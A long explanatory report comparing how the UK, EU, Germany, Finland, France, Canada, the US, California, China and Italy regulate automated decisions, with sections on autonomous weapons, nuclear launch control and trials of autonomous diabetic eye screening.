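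The test is weaker for the intelligence services, whose decisions count as entirely automated only if the process gives nobody an opportunity to accept, reject or influence them. A decision would not count as entirely automated if an official could have stepped in, even if that official never looked at the case.

The police must generally provide the four safeguards, but they can withhold them for reasons such as protecting an investigation. If they do, they must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspect might therefore get a human review without knowing that software had made a decision about him.

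The regulator's draft guidance, the ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), is more demanding than the Act's wording. The reviewer should meet the ICO's criteria for every decision about a person. Checking a sample isn't enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as human involvement either. The organisation should also record what the reviewer did. In one of the ICO's examples of meaningful involvement, a clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the data before issuing a warning.

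An agency that lets software decide ordinary claims and passes the difficult ones to officers would therefore be making automated decisions about the ordinary claimants, even if a panel rechecked 200 of those decisions every month. The monthly check may be a very good way to find errors, but the agency would still have to give every ordinary claimant the safeguards.

The draft is less strict about fixed rules. According to the ICO, a system makes a decision only if it evaluates or analyses personal information. When a business decides which payment cards to accept and software turns away the others, a human has made the decision in advance. This is sensible for payment cards, but a benefit agency might use the same argument to deny safeguards to claimants whom software refuses for having savings above a limit. The Act contains no such exemption, and Robodebt showed how much damage a fixed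 rule can do when the software has the wrong facts. The ICO should say more clearly that the exemption doesn't cover benefit refusals, which it lists elsewhere in the draft as decisions with a legal effect.

The guidance was probably still unfinished in mid-November 2026. The ICO published the draft on 31 March and took comments until 29 May. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the ICO said the final version would follow in the summer, but the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists "forthcoming AI and ADM guidance products" among its next steps. Since 12 May, the ICO has also had a duty to write a statutory code on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account in relevant cases, but Mondaq doesn't expect it to take effect before 2027.

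### Is it better to forbid or to permit?

The best reason for a ban is that it protects people who never complain. A right to contest a decision helps only those who know about the decision, understand it and have the energy to object, as Robodebt showed. Under a ban, the organisation has to find a legal basis before it automates a decision, and a regulator can act without waiting for a victim to complain.

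The argument for the British approach is that the EU's exceptions have little to do with how well a system works. A bank may use a mediocre model to refuse loans if the decision is necessary for a contract. A charity with an excellent model for sharing out hardship grants may have no contract and no authorising law, so it would have to ask desperate people for consent. In Britain, both could automate these decisions but would have to offer safeguards.

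A ban also gives organisations a reason to pretend that a person made the decision. An employer that can't lawfully automate rejections can ask a manager to click "confirm" and then say that she decided. Where automation is legal, the employer has less to gain from pretending, but it can still do so to avoid the safeguards. Many of the employers the ICO spoke to hadn't set these up.

A ban seems better for decisions that do serious harm before anyone can contest them, such as stopping the income of someone with no savings. Allowing the decision with safeguards seems better when a mistake does little harm and is easy to notice and reverse. Neither law quite draws this distinction. Both have stricter rules for sensitive data, but a refusal based only on bank records can lead to an eviction as easily as one based on medical records.

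### The AI Act regulates the system

Article 22 asks whether a person took part in a decision, and it sets no standard for the software. The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, approaches the problem from the other side. It bans a few uses of AI outright but allows most dangerous ones, which it calls high-risk, provided that the system meets certain standards. Its list of high-risk uses in Annex III includes hiring, credit scoring and deciding who is eligible for essential public benefits. (Canada and some American authorities also set duties by level of risk.)

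Article 10 requires training, validation and test data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors in view of the system's purpose. (Developers use validation data to adjust a model during development.) The data must also have appropriate statistical properties for the people on whom the organisation means to use the system, and must reflect the place and setting where it will be used.

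The article also requires developers to consider where the data came from, how people labelled them, and what the data are supposed to measure. Developers must assess whether they have enough suitable data, look for biases that could harm people, and identify gaps and decide how to deal with them.

These duties cover most of the defects in the benefit agency's records. Claims decided under old criteria may no longer be relevant. The officers' misunderstanding of the rare condition is a labelling error, and having only 160 training claims involving it is a gap. To decide whether 160 is enough, the developer still needs a calculation like Riley and colleagues'. The developer could also comply by limiting the system to ordinary claims, if the software can recognise the others and pass them to officers.

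Article 10 is harder to apply to a language model that another company trained, because the agency can check the claims it uses for testing but not the text the company used for training.

Checking for bias can also require sensitive data. A developer can't find out whether a model wrongly refuses more people from an ethnic minority without knowing who belongs to that minority. Arnold & Porter's *EU Digital Omnibus* explains that the Commission proposed a new Article 4a, which would let developers use sensitive data to find and correct bias in exceptional cases, if other data wouldn't work. They would have to delete the sensitive data afterwards.

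Article 14 requires developers to design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, interpret and override its output, and stop it. They should also be able to remain aware of automation bias. Given how doctors and radiologists performed with wrong advice, awareness alone probably won't protect many claimants.

Human oversight under Article 14 also doesn't have to mean that a person approves each result. A supervisor who watches a dashboard and can halt the system might be enough for some uses. The Act is stricter about identifying people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for areas such as policing and border control.

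Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy throughout the system's life, and developers must state in the instructions what that level is and how they measured it. The article doesn't define "appropriate", so a developer could declare an accuracy of 95% without showing how many people with the rare condition the model wrongly refuses. It also requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs become the data for later decisions. That would happen at the benefit agency if the model learned from its own refusals.

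The main duties don't apply yet. They were due to start for the Annex III uses in August 2026, but the EU postponed them because standards, guidance and national authorities weren't ready. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Council adopted the amending law on 29 June 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*.

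Meeting the AI Act's standards doesn't make an automated decision lawful under the GDPR. Even if the agency's model satisfied Articles 10, 14 and 15 of the AI Act, the agency would still need an exception to Article 22 of the GDPR before it could let the model refuse claims on its own. Some automated decisions also fall outside the AI Act, because its preamble excludes software that only follows rules written by people. A system like Robodebt would therefore probably be exempt from the Act's duties on data and accuracy.

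### National limits on what officials may automate

Article 22 lets national law authorise automated decisions, so each country can choose where its officials must stay involved. Germany, Finland and France have chosen different tests.

Since 2017, section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act has let an authority fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the official has neither discretion nor a margin of assessment. An official has discretion when the law lets her choose between outcomes, as when she may write off a debt for hardship. She has a margin of assessment when a court would largely accept her judgment on whether a vague requirement is met, as it might with an examiner's grade. This fits the earlier conclusion that a person must decide when the law deliberately leaves the answer open.

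Section 31a of the tenth book of Germany's Social Code lets an agency automate a decision on social benefits if nothing about the case calls for an official. The agency must also take account of relevant facts that the claimant has given and that the automated procedure would otherwise miss. This rule protects people like the claimant who wrote in her covering letter that she suddenly goes blind once a month, but the agency still needs some way to notice the letter. German tax law addresses this problem by allowing a tax return to include a box for unusual circumstances. If the taxpayer writes in it, an official has reason to handle the case.

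Finland's rules, which took effect in May 2023, restrict both the decisions an authority may automate and the software it may use. An authority may automate a case if nothing in it needs individual consideration, or if an official has already considered the parts that do. The software must follow rules that a person wrote in advance. A model trained on 40,000 old claims therefore can't decide cases, however accurate it is, though an official could still use it for advice. The person affected must normally be able to object free of charge, and software cannot decide the objection.

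In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council upheld a law that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. But it said that an authority must control the algorithm and any changes to it well enough to explain to each person, in detail and intelligibly, how it processed their case. Authorities therefore can't rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without their control and approval.

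An agency could still use machine learning if it trained a model once, tested it and then froze it, because the model would no longer revise its own rules. The agency would have to explain each result in detail, which is possible for a regression with 20 weights but very difficult for a language model. The law also required authorities to tell people that an algorithm had made the decision, and barred them from deciding appeals by algorithm alone. It excluded sensitive data, so a French agency couldn't let even a simple, frozen model decide disability claims from medical records by itself.

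None of the three national tests depends on the software's error rate. In Finland, a model that made half as many mistakes as the officers still could not legally be the sole decision-maker, but a bad rule written by an official would satisfy the requirement for human-written rules. The advantage of the Finnish approach is that a lawyer can read the rule and find the mistake before anyone runs the software. Someone with the authority to stop Robodebt could have seen the flaw by reading its formula, without running any test cases.

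## Which decisions do governments reserve for people?

Germany, Finland and France set legal tests for which official decisions software may make. Canada and the United States have instead had officials rate the risk of each system. Other rules require a person to make particular decisions, such as decisions to refuse treatment to a patient or launch a nuclear weapon.

### Canada's questionnaire

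The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers software that makes an official decision about someone or helps an officer make one. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* explains that the software must replace or assist human judgment. The directive covers a tool that recommends refusing a benefit, but not one that turns away applicants under 18 if the regulations clearly set that age limit. It also excludes plain calculations, so a department might have argued that Robodebt's division by 26 was exempt.

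Before using a system, the department has to complete a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The May 2026 version has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards, worth up to 77. The topics of the risk questions include how vulnerable the clients are, how long the effects last and whether anyone can reverse them. The score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the system gets.

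| Level | Score | Typical effects | Who may decide | Outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Little or none, brief and reversible | Software alone | None |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | Software alone | At least one |
| III | 51–75% | High, lasting and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | At least one |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high, permanent and irreversible | A person makes the final decision | At least two |

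The rules on who may decide come from the directive's 2023 text. That text also requires the department's most senior official to approve a level III system and the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, to approve a level IV one. The government amended the directive on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the changes as more transparency, stronger accountability for senior officials, and better testing and monitoring, and mentions no change to the level at which a person must decide.

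A department takes 15% off its risk score if it earns at least 80% of the points on the safeguard questions, and takes nothing off otherwise.

For example, PSPC, the department that handles Canadian public servants' pay, wanted an AI assistant to help its staff clear a backlog of pay cases more than a year old. The assistant would look up the relevant rules, compare them with the employee's records and recommend what to do. PSPC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* gave the project 54 of 126 possible risk points (43%) and 38 of 46 possible safeguard points (83%), using the maximums from an earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The safeguard score qualified the project for the 15% reduction, which lowered its risk score to 46 points (37%) and put the assistant at level II.

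PSPC planned for staff to make every decision, although level II didn't require it. If the department later let the assistant decide alone, it would have to assess the project again. The project's score would probably rise, but it would have to rise by about 22 points before a person was required to make the final decision.

Some of PSPC's answers are also questionable. When asked how the decision would affect people's health and well-being, PSPC wrote that its own staff would have fewer dull tasks. It rated the effect on people's economic interests as "little to no impact", although the decisions concern whether employees receive the right pay. Its explanation mentioned cost savings and resolving cases faster, but not what a wrong decision would cost an employee. More candid answers to these two questions alone probably wouldn't have changed the level, but the answers PSPC gave show how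 a department can overlook the people it is deciding about.

### Weaknesses in the scoring

The 80% threshold can determine whether a person has to be involved. Suppose the benefit agency's model scores 95 of the 169 risk points in the current questionnaire, or 56%. If the agency earns 61 of the 77 safeguard points, it falls short of 80%, so the model stays at level III and an officer must make the final decision. If it earns 62, it deducts 15% from the risk score, which falls to 48%, and the software may decide alone. The extra point could come from a question about consultation or privacy, which wouldn't make the model more accurate.

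Departments filling in the questionnaire must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. This is sensible for questions about safeguards, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm. But on questions about risk, a department that doesn't know whether its decisions are reversible gets the same score as one that knows they are. If unknown answers about risk got the highest score instead, departments would have a reason to find out.

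Canada's process relies on self-assessment, as the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* points out. Peer review is meant to make up for this. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems* asks experts to check the questionnaire first, and to continue only after the department has dealt with any answers that need correcting. They then review the data quality, the model and the plans for managing risks. At level IV, they must produce at least two independent reports. The department must publish the review or a plain-language summary before it starts using the system.

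The reviewers don't necessarily repeat the department's tests, and the department can reject their recommendations if it gives a reason. But an expert who reads the benefit agency's documents might notice that only 160 training claims involve the rare condition. The guide specifically mentions a lack of representation in training data and tells departments to point out incomplete or biased data themselves.

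The 2023 directive requires departments to use relevant, accurate and up-to-date data and to test for unintended bias. A draft of the later amendments, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), added testing for accuracy and explicitly applied the data requirements to training data. It also required departments to record when officers overrule the system and to use those records to find problems. This would help expose a repeated mistake, but only if officers notice it.

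None of these requirements sets a minimum number of cases. Data questions account for up to 55 of the 169 risk points, slightly more than questions about the impact on people, but they cover matters such as whether the data are personal or classified. A system could therefore get a high risk score because its data are sensitive, even if it has plenty of data.

### Approving by machine, refusing by hand

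Canada's immigration department distinguishes between approving and refusing an application, which the four levels don't. According to the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, the department's tools approve the eligibility of routine applications for visitor visas, some work permits and family sponsorship. An officer then usually checks whether the person is admissible to Canada and makes the final decision. For electronic travel authorisations and a temporary scheme for Ukrainians, software makes the final decision on some applications, but only to approve them.

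The department lists no tool that refuses an application by itself. This protects applicants from wrongful refusal by software, while automated approvals speed up straightforward cases. But an officer who knows that the software usually approves good applications may still become suspicious of one it did not approve. A wrongful approval can also harm other people, for example if software approves the release of a dangerous prisoner.

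### The American memorandum

In April 2025, the US budget office set rules for federal agencies' use of AI in memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025). The memorandum has a single risk category, "high-impact AI", which covers systems whose output is "a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on matters such as civil rights, health, safety, employment or access to government services.

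Deciding who gets a federal benefit, detecting benefit fraud, diagnosing patients and assessing defendants for bail are all presumed to be high-impact uses of AI. An official who thinks a listed use doesn't meet the definition must explain why in writing. A system stays in the category even if a human reviews its output, whereas the ban in Article 22 of the EU's GDPR doesn't apply when a human has real involvement in the decision. But the category's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people, so it wouldn't cover a scheme like Robodebt.

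For each high-impact use, an agency must:

- test the system before using it, in a way that reflects expected real-world results;
- write an impact assessment, which someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system must review;
- monitor the system for harm and for changes in its performance;
- train the staff who operate it;
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe;
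- give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate;
- let users and the public give feedback, where appropriate.

The impact assessment has to summarise the data used to develop, train and test the system and explain whether the data suit its purpose. For the rare condition, an honest summary would show how few claims the agency had. The agency could still use the system if an official signed to accept the risk, because the memorandum doesn't prohibit agencies from letting software make high-impact decisions. It does require a person to oversee the system and, in appropriate cases, hear the appeal.

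An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or "create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must report the waiver to the budget office within 30 days and renew it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt if the chief AI officer certifies them, although wrongly refusing someone a benefit harms that person just as much in a small pilot. People should be able to opt out of these pilots where possible.

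*Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) compares the memorandum with the Biden administration rules it replaced in 2025. Langevin found that the memorandum kept the requirements for impact assessments, testing and staff training, but no longer required agencies to notify the public in plain language or let people opt out of certain AI decisions. She also expected agencies to apply the rules unevenly, since only some have specialist teams. The agency that supervises offenders in Washington, for example, was still working out its procedures.

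### What agencies had done by April 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to put the minimum practices in place or stop using the systems that didn't comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports on what 28 agencies had done, based on their public inventories and their answers to questions.

| Agency | Position shortly after the deadline |
|---|---|
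| Veterans Affairs | Completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses; moved four others back to an earlier stage or retired them |
| Labor | Reported full compliance; listed one high-impact use |
| NASA | Removed uses that didn't comply; its one high-impact use still lacked an independent review and finished monitoring plans |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information about appeals for the other two |
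| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified a records system as not high-impact; its one deployed high-impact use didn't yet meet every requirement |
| Energy | Reclassified two uses, including Microsoft's Copilot assistant, as not high-impact |
| Homeland Security, Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | Published no updated inventory and didn't respond |

Reclassifying a system exempts it from the requirements, so agencies have an incentive to do it, but the change can also be correct. An office assistant that drafts emails is not normally a principal basis for decisions about anyone's rights, so the Energy Department may have corrected a mistake. Readers of the inventory can't tell whether it did without knowing how staff use the assistant.

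The Department of Homeland Security's silence is more worrying because its officers use an app called Mobile Fortify to photograph people and check their identities against a database. A wrong match could have serious consequences for the person photographed. A partial government shutdown had disrupted the department for more than 50 days, but the department had also had a year's notice.

Waivers were rare. FedScoop found one at the Energy Department, which excused a document-search tool from independent review even though it had classed the tool as not high-impact. The inventories show whether agencies filled in the required entries, but they are weak evidence of how well anyone tested the systems. Veterans Affairs completed nine entries for each of its 90 uses, including tools that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast scans, but completing the entries does not show how many cancers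 those tools missed.

### Insurance refusals and dismissals

In California, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide for a health insurer that a treatment isn't medically necessary. Under the Physicians Make Decisions Act, which took effect in January 2025, an insurer's software "shall not deny, delay, or modify health care services" on that ground. The person deciding must consider the treating doctor's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

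The bill's author, Senator Josh Becker, argued that an algorithm can't fully understand a patient's medical history and needs. Better software may weaken this argument, which is partly about accuracy, but the law applies however accurate the software becomes. The law also lets insurers approve treatment automatically, much as the Canadian immigration tools approve applications.

Requiring a doctor to make the decision doesn't guarantee a careful review. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at Cigna, an American insurer, had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed ProPublica's account of its system. California law now specifies what the doctor has to consider, and that review can't be done in 1.2 seconds. But a regulator would still need the insurer's records to check whether the doctor did it.

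In October 2025, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the No Robo Bosses Act, which would have barred employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. He objected that its notice requirements would burden even businesses that used harmless tools. In September 2026, the state adopted a law against dismissals made by AI alone.

The vetoed bill tried to prevent token reviews. If an employer relied mainly on software, a human reviewer would have had to look for other relevant information, such as personnel files or a supervisor's evaluation. For example, if a warehouse worker's software score fell because his scanner was broken, the reviewer would need to check the scanner to find the error.

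### Judgments in court

In an opinion published in December 2022, China's Supreme People's Court encouraged courts to use AI but ruled out letting it replace judges, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI results only for reference and remain responsible for their judgments. Users may also decline the AI's help or stop using it at any time.

The court based its rule on who has authority to judge, so better technology can't satisfy it. If the court had been worried only about mistakes, it could have set an accuracy standard for AI.

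Article 15 of Italy's September 2025 AI law reserves for judges every decision on interpreting and applying the law, assessing facts and evidence, and making orders. A judge therefore may not let software decide which witness to believe and then sign the judgment. Courts may still use AI for administrative work.

Rules that reserve decisions for human judges are easiest to defend when the law leaves the judge real discretion. They are harder to defend for a parking fine where nobody disputes the facts, because people may wait months for a judge to reach the only possible result. One argument for requiring a judge even then is that a party who loses to the state should be able to hold a particular judge responsible, though a right to appeal to a judge could provide some of that accountability with less delay.

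### Lethal force

The Canadian and American risk ratings don't cover most of the gravest decisions. M-25-21 counts attacks that could seriously injure people as high-impact uses, but it exempts national security systems, which include military weapons. Canada's directive doesn't bind the Canadian Armed Forces.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. The directive doesn't ban such weapons or require a person to approve each target. Senior officials must review most of these weapons before development and again before use, though the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent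 military need.

The word "appropriate" allows for defensive weapons that fire without a person approving each shot. A missile travelling at 900 metres a second covers 20 kilometres in about 22 seconds. If several arrive at once, a ship's crew can't assess each one and approve a shot in time, so navies have used automatic defensive guns for decades. The directive exempts such defences from the senior review if an operator supervises them.

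Another military reason for autonomy is that an enemy can jam the radio link between a drone and its pilot. A drone that can finish an attack by itself is still useful after it loses contact. Autonomy can also keep soldiers away from danger. Some supporters add that a machine might kill fewer civilians than frightened troops do, because it doesn't panic or take revenge. A country that gives up autonomous weapons may have to fight one that hasn't.

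These arguments are strongest where a target is easy to recognise and few civilians are nearby, as with a missile approaching a ship at sea. They are weaker in a city, where a weapon might have to distinguish a fighter from a shopkeeper, or detect that a wounded soldier is trying to surrender. People surrender in many ways, and recordings of people surrendering to a drone are probably scarce. Developers could stage more examples, but only of the kinds of surrender they thought of.

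The Pentagon's directive requires realistic testing, including against an enemy who adapts. This is hard because an enemy will deliberately create situations the weapon hasn't encountered. Putting a person in charge doesn't solve the problem either if she has only moments to decide. In March 2003, an American Patriot missile battery in the Gulf mistook a returning British Tornado jet for an enemy missile. The crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen.

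### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic, which makes the language model Claude, had a contract with the Pentagon that excluded some uses. In early 2026, the Pentagon demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

He argued that current frontier AI systems weren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, and that using them would put soldiers and civilians at risk. He accepted that such weapons might one day prove critical for national defence, so better evidence could overcome this objection. He objected to mass surveillance because it conflicted with democratic values, and a more accurate model wouldn't change that.

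The Pentagon denied that it wanted weapons that worked without human involvement, but argued that a private supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. This argument has some merit, because elected governments, unlike companies, answer to voters for how they use force. But a supplier may know more than its customer about how its product fails, and nobody expects a manufacturer to sell a part for a use it considers unsafe. The government ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a military supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued.

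### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. They asked a group of experts to draft elements of a possible agreement before the convention's review conference in November 2026. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, called for a binding treaty by 2026. In December 2024, the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations.

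The expert group works by consensus, so a single country can block a text that almost everyone else supports. Even a protocol adopted in November 2026 could not yet bind any country, because a new protocol takes effect only six months after 20 countries have accepted it. At the end of 2026, therefore, no treaty specifically about autonomous weapons is in force. The general laws of war still apply to these weapons, including the duty to distinguish fighters from civilians.

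### Nuclear launch

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" in Lima on 16 November 2024, according to the White House. The Pentagon had already committed in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to the president's decisions about starting or ending the use of nuclear weapons.

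The consequences alone would justify the rule, since nobody can reverse a launch or compensate its victims. Accuracy is also a serious problem. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real attack to involve far more missiles. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the warning.

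No country has launched nuclear missiles at another, so a model would have no real attacks to learn from, only simulations and many years without an attack. Because attacks are so rare, most alarms could be false even if the warning system were very accurate. Suppose the true chance of an attack on any day is one in a million, and a warning system always detects an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 100,000. It would raise a false alarm only about once every 270 years, but 10 out of every 11 alarms would still be false.

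Deterrence is the main argument for automating nuclear retaliation. If an enemy believes it can destroy a country's leaders before they order a response, a system that retaliates without them might discourage the attack. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose, although by most accounts a human crew still had to launch the missiles. Protecting leaders and their communications serves the same aim without letting a false alarm start a war.

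The Lima statement is a political commitment that gives neither country a way to check what the other does. It covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so both countries can still use AI in the warning systems that inform that decision. A president with ten minutes to decide and a confident but mistaken AI report would formally be in control, but her choice might depend almost entirely on the report.

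### What triggers the rules

The main ground for each rule affects whether better software could ever change the outcome.

| Rule | Main trigger | Could a more accurate system decide alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's directive | Severity, measured by a score | Only if its score is 50% or lower |
| M-25-21 | Severity | Yes, with the minimum practices |
| California on treatment | A refusal, delay or change | No |
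| California on dismissals | A dismissal | No |
| Courts in China and Italy | Judicial authority and discretion | No |
| Pentagon directive | Severity and doubts about performance | Yes, usually after senior review |
| Nuclear launch | Severity | No |
| Anthropic's limit on weapons | Doubts about reliability | Possibly |

Severity is the most common reason governments reserve a decision for people, probably because officials can judge it from the decision itself. They can tell that a dismissal is serious without knowing what software an employer will buy. Accuracy depends on the system and changes with each version, so a law based on current accuracy might need yearly amendments.

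Governments almost never reserve a decision for people because training data are scarce. The withdrawn UK list of 2024 was an exception, as it included contexts with limited data among the uses to avoid. Other rules, such as the EU's AI Act, treat weak data as a defect that the developer must address. California comes a little closer by forbidding insurers' software to base a decision solely on a "group dataset", but its rule requires information about the particular patient and sets no minimum number of similar patients in the training data. The American memorandum even encourages agencies to favour models built with less data where possible, as well as models that need less computing power and are easier to explain.

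A shortage of data usually affects only some of the people within a category, so a law that names "disability benefits" can't separate the 49,800 ordinary claims from the 200 that involve a rare condition. Sorting claims by severity doesn't separate them either, because a refusal may do the same harm to both groups. Under the Canadian and American rules, claimants with the rare condition depend on a reviewer asking how many claims like theirs the agency has, and on an official being willing to act on the answer.

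## What would justify full automation of a high-stakes decision?

The number of similar past claims is only one of the things an agency should establish before it lets software decide alone. It should be able to show that it has:

- a lawful basis for the decision, such as a statute that authorises it;
- a defined population, so that staff know whose cases the software may decide and whose it must pass on;
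- enough relevant data on each group in that population, at least for testing;
- an error rate measured on new cases and compared with what people actually do now;
- evidence that the remaining errors would do only limited harm, or harm it can put right;
- an appeal that reaches an independent person before the harm happens;
- monitoring that finds mistakes nobody complains about;
- a condition, written down beforehand, for switching the system off.

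The agency that wants to use the system should have to show all this. A supplier can provide much of the evidence, but only the agency knows who applies to it and what its officers get wrong. Someone independent of both should check the results. The agency should also set its pass marks before the test, because a team that has just scored 94% will easily persuade itself that 94% is enough.

Doing well on one requirement doesn't make up for failing another, so a very accurate model still needs a lawful basis. But the amount of proof needed can reasonably depend on how much harm a mistake would do, and a modest test may be enough if a mistake would only waste someone's afternoon.

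### Screening for diabetic eye disease

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and eventually cause blindness. Treatment works best early, but fewer than half of patients with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of IDx-DR, software that could do this screening in an ordinary doctor's practice. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye. The software then reports whether it found more than mild disease, or that the photographs aren't good enough to tell. Patients with a positive result go to an eye specialist, and no doctor has to interpret the photographs first.

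The trial included only adults with diabetes who had no earlier diagnosis of the eye disease and no symptoms such as persistent blurred vision. It enrolled 900 people at ten practices. The staff who took the photographs had never done so before and received four hours of training. The software's maker paid for the trial, but an outside company locked the software beforehand and denied the maker access until the trial ended. A specialist reading centre determined the correct answers from wider and better photographs.

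The researchers had set the pass marks in advance, with advice from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American regulator of medical devices.

| | Rate to beat | Target | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (diseased patients flagged) | 75% | 85% | 87.2% (81.8–91.2%) |
| Specificity (other patients cleared) | 77.5% | 82.5% | 90.7% (88.3–92.7%) |

The trial had to rule out the rates in the first column to succeed, and it did so comfortably. It didn't prove that sensitivity is above 85%, because the interval goes down to 81.8%.

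The software missed 25 of the 198 patients with more than mild disease and wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 others. A patient who is wrongly flagged has to visit a specialist, who can see that the eye doesn't need treatment. A miss is more serious, but the software caught 37 of the 38 patients whose photographs showed disease that threatened their sight. Patients it clears should also come back a year later, although the software may then make the same mistake.

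The software gave no answer for another 33 patients because their photographs were too poor. Ten of them had the disease, so a clinic must send such patients to a specialist and not treat a missing result as a negative one. The reading centre had no complete result for a further 40 patients. Even if the software had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the rate it had to exceed.

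Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists, judged by the same standard, found only 33%, 34% and 73% of cases. The comparison is indirect because those doctors examined different patients. The trial is also weak evidence about groups with few patients in it. It found no significant difference by race, but only 12 of the 819 patients in the analysis were Asian, and perhaps three of them had the disease.

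An almost identical version of the software had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, about ten percentage points higher than in real practices. An agency should consider this gap when a supplier offers it laboratory results.

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 for patients like those in the trial. It was the first AI system that the FDA allowed to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the result.

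### Eye screening since the trial

According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker reports that more than 1,000 clinics have used the system. The maker also accepts liability by contract in place of the clinicians, which gives it a reason to care about missed diagnoses.

Researchers have since tested several similar systems. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* summarises a study of 30,405 consecutive screenings in England, in which another system, EyeArt, detected 95.7% of the cases that needed a referral. It also describes a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. The trial may matter more, because even an excellent specialist can't detect disease in patients who don't attend screening.

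*The Value of Automated Diabetic Retinopathy Screening with the EyeArt System* (Bhaskaranand, Ramachandra and colleagues, 2019) used photographs from 101,710 patient visits. Because the photographs already existed, the researchers could measure accuracy but not whether screening saved anyone's sight. Several of them worked for EyeArt's maker. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three trials of another system in over 1,200 patients. Many of these researchers also work for the system's maker.

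When the company behind IDx-DR wanted to use a cheaper handheld camera, it properly tested the new version instead of relying on the old result. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study, which was conducted at eight practices and had publicly registered endpoints.

Monitoring is harder because specialists see only the patients the software flags, so they never discover the cases it misses. Clinics could send photographs from a random sample of cleared patients to a reading centre. In the trial, 25 of the 581 cleared patients had the disease. At that rate, a sample of 500 would include about 20 missed cases.

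Even with this gap, the case for automating the screening is strong, because the software decides only who should see a specialist, and many patients would otherwise have no examination.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing something riskier by letting a company called Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions. The state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend state rules to test AI, approved the trial. The terms are in its *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

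A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks a database for a more recent prescription and asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent tests. It can then renew the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It can't start a new drug or change a dose, and it must pass complicated cases to a doctor.

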